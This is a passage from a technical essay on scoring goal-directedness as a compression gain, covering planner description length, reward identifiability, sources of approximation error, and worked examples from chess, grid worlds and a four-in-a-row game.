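| What the observer counts for the planner | Bits | Games needed for a positive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| The training program | 400,000 | 10,020 |
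| The prequential estimate | 1.5 million | 38,000 |
| Every weight, at 8 bits each | 8 billion | 200 million |

Counting the training program gives a lower figure than the prequential estimate because the receiver has to repeat a year of self-play. The prequential estimate leaves out the learning algorithm, which the receiver also needs.

Finzi and colleagues warn that the prequential estimate isn't rigorous. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may be too high or too low, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run in the available time. Their alternative, requential coding, trains a student network on examples drawn from a teacher network and sends only enough information to pick out those examples. This gives an actual code for the student, with a known running time. The code is usually several times shorter than the prequential estimate, but takes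 2 to 10 times as long to compute. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method provides a differentiable measure that takes little compute for each batch, so an observer couldn't easily use them as a penalty when fitting a reward with gradients.

### When the planner is unknown

Counting the planner's length might seem to allow the observer to infer the planner along with the reward, by choosing the pair with the shortest total description. The observer still couldn't tell seeking a goal from avoiding it, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem goes further. Any planner and reward together determine a policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But anyone who has the policy can turn it into a pair by adding only a few bits, in at least three ways:

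- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with the action-matching reward
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three pairs are within a constant of the shortest possible description. So if devices may be any program, an observer who lets the planner vary and counts its length can't find a compression gain above a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann also give an informal argument that a realistic account of a person is longer than these pairs. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine, and the policy alone doesn't settle which choices are biases and which are preferences.

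Counting running time doesn't help either. The planner that ignores the reward takes no longer than the policy itself. The planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward would normally run the policy once for every action, but it can include a short test that recognises a reward for matching the policy's action, and then run the policy just once. The observer therefore still has to make assumptions about the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the system's internal algorithm could help. For example, a poker player may call because she wants to win the money or because she wants to lose it to her opponent. The action is the same in both cases, but the way she estimates her chances differs.

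Kosoy replies that her measure rejects contrived rewards because it looks for a policy far more complex than its goal. The action-matching reward is never far simpler than the policy it matches, whereas a simple goal that is hard to achieve can be. She also conjectured that if a system scores highly enough for two combinations of goal and prior, the best policy for one will be nearly the best for the other. An observer could then act on the system's goals without knowing which description of them is right. Kosoy has since said that her formal statement of the conjecture is probably false, though another version might hold.

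The reply is convincing for the action-matching reward but doesn't answer the whole objection. Her measure excludes the other two pairs by assuming that the system is trying to maximise its goal. It may also give a low score to a person with systematic biases, because a simple policy might achieve that person's real goals just as well. The measure is therefore better suited to finding the goals of very competent systems than to separating ordinary people's goals from their mistakes.

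### What would settle the choice

Whether the planner should count depends partly on the purpose of the score. An observer who wants to rank systems by their gains can leave out a planner common to all of them, because including it would lower every gain by the same amount. An observer who wants to know whether assuming a goal makes a system easier to predict on a particular computer should set a time limit and consider only descriptions that run within it. In either case, the time needed to evaluate a reward should count, because otherwise the reward could contain a slow device whose running time is ignored.

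Researchers could test the remaining options by training some systems to pursue known goals, building others from reflexes, and calculating every gain with each way of counting the planner. The best way of counting would separate the two groups most reliably and identify goals that still predicted behaviour after the environment changed. On long enough records, the choice would stop mattering. In the chess example, all four ways of counting give a positive gain after about 200 million games.

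## How large the errors are and which way they point

Whether an approximate score is meaningful depends on what the observer wants to know. Orseau and colleagues make agency relative to the observer and suggest that the weights of devices could depend on the observer's computing power. By that standard, a weak planner gives the right score for an observer who has only that planner, because the score measures how much assuming the goal helps that observer predict the system. Someone who wants to know whether the system pursues a goal at all needs the score that a better planner would give. A low score from a weak planner is weak evidence on that question, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This observer therefore has to know how far the approximate score can be from the exact one, and in which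 direction.

### Five sources of error

The observer can split the error in the agent description's length into five parts by changing one ingredient of the exact calculation at a time:

$$\hat L_{\text{agent}} - L_{\text{agent}} = \delta_{\text{search}} + \delta_{\text{plan}} + \delta_{\text{slips}} - \delta_{\text{length}} + \delta_{\text{sampling}}$$

A positive total makes the agent description too long and hides goal-directedness, while a negative total exaggerates goal-directedness. The order of the changes affects the size of each part but not the total.

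Leaving rewards out of the mixture can only lengthen the agent description. If the remaining rewards supply a fraction c of the mixture's probability for the record, the description grows by log₂(1/c) bits. Losing half of the probability adds 1 bit, and losing 99.9 per cent adds about 10. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. Describing it as a device takes 20.09 nats, and describing it as an agent takes 45.55. They remark that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but their list of goals contains only four balloons. Adding wall avoidance to the list would probably not change which description is shorter, because most cells offer several moves that avoid a wall.

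Fitting a reward to too few runs has a similar effect, but it shrinks quickly as runs are added. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The expected extra code length per run, compared with the best reward in the class, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs.

A planner that misses good moves usually makes the right goal look worse than it is. Planners that happen to make the same mistakes as the system are an exception. So are planners that have learned from the system's own record, and these can make a wrong goal look right.

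A wrong model of an agent's mistakes makes the agent look less goal-directed on average, because encoding one policy's actions with another policy's probabilities adds their KL divergence to the average code length, and this divergence is never negative. A very flexible model makes the agent look more goal-directed if the observer doesn't count the bits needed to specify it. For example, if every state has its own slip rate for every action, the rates amount to a device description, and the observer wrongly attributes the compression they provide to the goal.

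Omitting the length penalty, which counts the bits needed to specify a reward, overstates the gain by exactly that many bits. The error is most extreme with action-matching rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inferring rewards of this kind, so an observer who allows them all and counts no bits for them will never find that describing the system as a device does better.

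The direction of sampling error depends on which quantity is sampled. Sampling too few rewards makes the agent description too long on average, while sampling too few runs to estimate the normalising constant Z makes the description too short.

The table shows how these errors affect each family of methods. It leaves out errors in the model of mistakes, which can occur in any family.

| Method | Rewards not searched | Planning errors | Length of the reward | Sampling |
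|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fitting | Hides | None with exact plans | Exaggerates if uncounted | Either |
| Adversarial training | Hides | Usually hides | Exaggerates if uncounted | Exaggerates |
| Action values first | Hides | Either | Either, depending on the prior | Either |
| Averaging over sampled rewards | None beyond sampling | None with exact plans | None | Hides |
| Trained planners | Hides | Usually hides | None if the observer counts the goal's name | None |
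| Named goals | Hides | None with exact plans | Exaggerates if uncounted | None |

Most rows contain errors in both directions, so the direction of the total error depends on their relative sizes. For example, MEG is a lower bound on its ideal value but can still exceed the compression gain. The device description can also cause errors in either direction, because a weak device model exaggerates the gain and a strong one understates it if its parameters aren't counted.

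### An observer with a weaker planner

Suppose a system makes 200 moves, choosing among four actions each time. Its goal takes 20 bits to name, and the best device description takes 250 bits. If the observer's planner picks the same action as the system a fraction p of the time, and the observer spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three actions, the agent description takes

$$20 + 200\Big[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{3}\Big]$$

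bits. At 80 per cent agreement, each of the 160 matches takes 0.32 bits and each of the 40 mismatches takes 3.91. The moves take 207.8 bits in all, and the gain is 250 − 227.8, or about 22 bits.

| Agreement | Matches (bits) | Mismatches (bits) | Agent description with goal (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.1 | 59.1 | 93.1 | +157 |
| 80% | 51.5 | 156.3 | 227.8 | +22 |
| 60% | 88.4 | 232.6 | 341.0 | −91 |

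The gain changes sign at about 77 per cent agreement. These figures assume that the observer knows the slip rate. Averaging over all possible rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, would lower each gain by about four bits.

A longer record doesn't correct this error. The device description takes 1.25 bits per move, and the agent description takes 1.61 at 60 per cent agreement. If both rates stay the same, the gain after 2,000 moves is about −730 bits. The 20 bits for the goal matter less, because at 80 per cent agreement the agent description makes up for them after 95 moves.

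When the observer's planner and the system disagree on a move, either could be mistaken, but the code length is the same. This can count against a system that plans better than its observer. Suppose the observer's planner looks three moves ahead. A system that uses the same planner and never slips agrees with it on all 200 moves, which gives a gain of 222 bits after averaging over slip rates. A much stronger system with the same goal looks further ahead and agrees on only 60 per cent of moves, so its gain is about −95 bits. The observer would wrongly conclude that only the weaker system has the goal.

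The observer could still identify the stronger system's goal. At 60 per cent agreement, the true goal gives a description of 341 bits, compared with 420 for an equally long goal that predicts nothing. The true goal clearly gives the shortest description of any goal on the list, although the device description is shorter still.

Soft-optimal policies reduce the error if most of the planner's mistakes are between moves it rates as nearly equal. Suppose that at 80 per cent agreement, 20 of the 40 mismatches and 20 of the matches occur at such choices. If the policy gives each of the two near-equal moves probability 0.48, encoding each of these 40 choices takes 1.06 bits. The other 160 choices, which include 20 mismatches, take 119 bits in total. The gain rises from 22 to 69 bits with the same planner.

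In chess, a planner and a player with the same goal often choose different moves. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared chess programs' choices with moves from human games. Two strong programs, Stockfish and Leela, chose the human move about 40 and 44 per cent of the time respectively. Here the planner is stronger than the players, the reverse of the example, and agreement rises as the players get closer to its level. On its highest setting in the test, Stockfish matched 36.9 per cent of moves in the lowest of three skill groups and 44.6 per cent of the masters' moves. A network trained to imitate players rated around 1100 is closer to the case of a weak observer. It matched 51.5 per cent of moves in the lowest group but 45.9 per cent of the masters' moves.

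The results of a strong system's moves may be easier to predict than the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers knew that it would try to win but could not predict exactly how. Suppose a system wins 40 games, where equally matched sides would each win half. Listing the results without assumptions takes 40 bits. Naming the goal takes 20 bits, and encoding the results takes another 3 if the observer then expects a win with probability 0.95. This saves 17 bits without a planner, but it is not a compression gain because it encodes results instead of actions. The rule "this side wins", which does not mention a goal, would predict the results just as well.

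### When the model of mistakes is wrong

The goal-switching run in *Agents and Devices* shows how much the agent model can matter. Letting the triangle change its goal shortened the agent description from 92.1 nats to 30.3, while the device description stayed at 64.5. The gain therefore rises from −27.7 nats to +34.2, and the evidence shifts from about 10¹² to 1 against an agent to 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of one. Both calculations use the same record, rewards, plans and device table.

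If the model allows only one goal, every step towards a second balloon counts as a mistake. The switching model needs extra nats only when the goal changes, about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 for a switch at step t with four goals, or 5.3 nats at step 50. Encoding a move directly takes only 1.39 nats, so the observer can't make a random walk look purposeful by assuming a new goal at every step.

Orseau and colleagues did not give the device model a similar extension. A device that could swap one set of reflexes for another partway through might also have needed fewer than 64.5 nats, so the 34.2 nats may be too favourable to the agent.

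Research on inverse reinforcement learning has mostly examined how a wrong model of a person's mistakes affects the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes a far-sighted planner with random slips concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's simulations, the inferred reward was much less accurate when the observer wrongly assumed such a planner than when the observer correctly modelled any of the irrationalities.

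Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under what it calls mild assumptions about people's behaviour, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the assumed and true models. That divergence is also the average extra code length, so when the assumptions hold, an observer whose description is nearly as short as possible has nearly the right reward.

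An observer can have the right reward and still get a bad code length. Economists face a similar problem when they fit dynamic models whose policies they can compute only approximately. Ackerberg, Geweke and Hahn (2009), in *Comments on “Convergence Properties of the Likelihood of Computed Dynamic Models”*, conclude that second-order errors in the policy have at most second-order effects on the estimated parameters. That result doesn't extend to the compression gain, because the gain depends on the total code length. An extra 0.1 bits per move adds up to 20 bits over 200 moves, which is as many bits as it takes to name the goal.

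### A strong network against a weak planner

Neural networks that do no planning can now predict many kinds of behaviour, so an observer may compare an excellent device description with a mediocre agent description. For example, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. Their data came from 10.9 million games that people played against a computer opponent on a phone app.

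The planning model searches ahead from the current position and evaluates the resulting positions by features such as three pieces in a row. To imitate human lapses, it adds noise and ignores some features at random. It was compared with networks that predict the next move directly from the board. On games held back for testing, the largest network matched 41.7 per cent of moves and needed an average of 1.87 nats to encode each move. The planning model matched 34.9 per cent and needed 2.17 nats.

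Earlier work with the same planning model found strong evidence that better players plan further ahead. Yet an observer who used the network as the device description, without counting its size, would conclude that the players were not trying to win. The data contain about 7.6 moves per game, so the difference of 0.30 nats per move gives odds of about ten to one against the players having that goal after one game.

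Counting the network's parameters can reverse this result. The network's saving of 0.30 nats per move comes to about 36 million bits over all 82.8 million moves. The networks had up to 80 hidden layers and up to 4,000 units in each fully connected layer, and a network with both maximums has about 2.6 billion weights. At one bit per weight, its description would be about 70 times as long as the saving. Prequential coding might shorten the description enough to restore the network's advantage, so the sign of the result depends on how the observer measures the network's description length.

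Kuperwajs and colleagues used the network to find where the planning model went wrong. The model didn't account for people's habit of often opening in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. A flaw in its search also made it miss immediate threats from the opponent, because it discarded the defensive moves before evaluating them. Correcting both errors recovered only 0.03 of the missing 0.30 nats.

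The network serves as an estimate of the best possible fit, because making it larger had almost stopped improving its predictions. An observer can use such a network to estimate how large the error in the agent description could be. On average, no description can predict a system's actions better than the system's true policy. Suppose the observer in the 200-move example trains a network on many other records from the same system, and the network encodes these 200 moves in 70 bits. With the 20-bit goal, the agent description probably can't be much shorter than 90 bits, so even a perfect planner would give a gain of at most about 160 bits. If the network needed 240 bits to encode the moves, no planner could produce a clear positive gain.

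Prediction without planning is still improving. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that matches 57.1 per cent of human chess moves, up from a previous best of 55.9 per cent on the same test. It has 79 million parameters, compared with 355 million for the earlier model, which also used search. An observer who upgrades the device description but keeps the old planner will see the gain fall even though the system hasn't changed.

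A fairer comparison would give both descriptions the same network, training data and computing time. The observer could train one copy of the network on the situation alone and another on the situation plus the planner's action values for a candidate goal. The reduction in code length, minus the bits needed to name the goal, would measure how much the goal improves the network's predictions. The improvement would be small if the network could already plan without being given those values.

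A comparison can also be unfair when the code lengths are computed with different formulas. In the Atari tests by Bajgar and colleagues, only QVIRL's code lengths benefited from averaging over uncertain action values, while those for the other three methods came from single estimates.

### Estimating code lengths from samples

Some planners, including the one for four in a row, use random numbers, so their moves vary from run to run. The observer has to run such a planner repeatedly to estimate the probability of the recorded move. *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) shows that any fixed number of runs gives a biased estimate of the code length.

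If none of the runs produces the recorded move, its estimated probability is zero and its code length is infinite. A common remedy is to add 1 to both the number of matches and the number of runs, which makes rare moves look too likely. For example, a move with probability 0.01 should take 4.61 nats, but with ten runs the corrected code length averages only 2.33. The system's rarest moves then take too few nats, which exaggerates the gain.

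Inverse binomial sampling avoids the bias by running the planner until it produces the recorded move. If this happens on run K, the estimated code length in nats is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}$$

or zero if the first run matches. A match on the fourth run gives 1.83 nats. The estimate is correct on average for any probability above zero, and a move with probability p takes an average of 1/p runs. The variance is never more than π²/6, so the standard deviation for 200 moves is at most 18 nats. Averaging ten repetitions reduces it to 5.7.

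Luck in the environment can also distort a code length. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods minimise the starting value minus the reward collected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when actions have uncertain results, this difference equals the code length only on average. Suppose a system chooses between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. With β = 1, both options have the same value, so encoding either choice takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the system gambles, the formula gives 5.69 − 10, or −4.31 nats, when it wins and 5.69 nats when it loses. An observer with only a few runs should therefore add up the log-probabilities of the actions instead.

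### When two scores can still be ranked

An observer may only need to know which of two systems has the higher gain. If the device descriptions are exact and e is the error in each agent description's length, the difference between the approximate gains of systems A and B is

$$\hat G_A - \hat G_B = (G_A - G_B) - (e_A - e_B)$$

Errors that are the same for both systems cancel, so the ranking is correct whenever the two errors differ by less than the true gains do. Planning errors cancel only if the planner predicts both systems about equally well, and in the three-move example it does not.

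The records should also be of similar length. An error of 0.1 nats per move adds up to 20 nats over 200 moves and 100 over 1,000, so a record can move down the ranking just because it is longer. For records of equal length, more data helps if the bias per move is the same for both systems. The difference between the true gains then usually grows in proportion to the number of moves, while random sampling error grows only with the square root of that number.

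In MacDermott and colleagues' experiments on ε-greedy systems with ε between 0.1 and 0.5, the scores for a fitted reward were more than ten times as high as those for the true reward, but the order was the same. The order did change for optimal policies with goals of different sizes, where the one-square goal scored highest with the true reward and the four-square goal scored highest with the fitted reward. The fitted score for the one-square goal was also the least certain, at 34.3 ± 2.6, so chance could partly explain why it was lower than the true-reward score of 37.8.

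They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the run in different parts of the environment, and the goal may then determine more of one policy's moves than the other's.

### Comparing approximate and exact scores

No published study seems to compute both approximate and exact compression gains for the same systems. The closest is Bajgar and colleagues' comparison of QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk, which mainly measures how well each method recovers the distribution of rewards.

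One of their measurements is relevant to code length. They compared the action probabilities that each method predicts with ValueWalk's, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The average distance was 0.207 for QVIRL and 0.250 for AVRIL, so although QVIRL's reward distribution was much better, its predicted actions were only modestly closer to ValueWalk's. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.207 means a KL divergence of at least 0.086 nats. If a system visits typical states, using QVIRL's probabilities to encode actions drawn from ValueWalk's would add at least 8.6 nats to the code length per 100 moves.

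A direct test would take little computation. Planning for every reward that covers one to three squares of a 10 by 10 grid takes about 17 minutes, so 100 grids would take a little over a day. Some systems would pursue known goals and others would follow reflexes, as in a test of how to count the planner, but here the goal-pursuing systems would also vary in skill and in the kinds of mistakes they make. The experimenters would compute the exact gain for every system, then apply each approximate method to the same records with the same device model. Replacing one ingredient at a time would give the size of each of the five errors.

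Small grids don't show how planners fail in large environments because they are too easy, so the experimenters would also have to weaken the observer's planner, for example by limiting how far it looks ahead. They could then plot the error against the difference in planning ability between system and observer. An approximation would be good enough for attributing goals if its gains usually had the right sign, and good enough for ranking if they came out in the right order. If both the signs and the order became unreliable as soon as the systems planned slightly better than the observer, a low score for a highly capable system would be almost no evidence about whether it has a goal.
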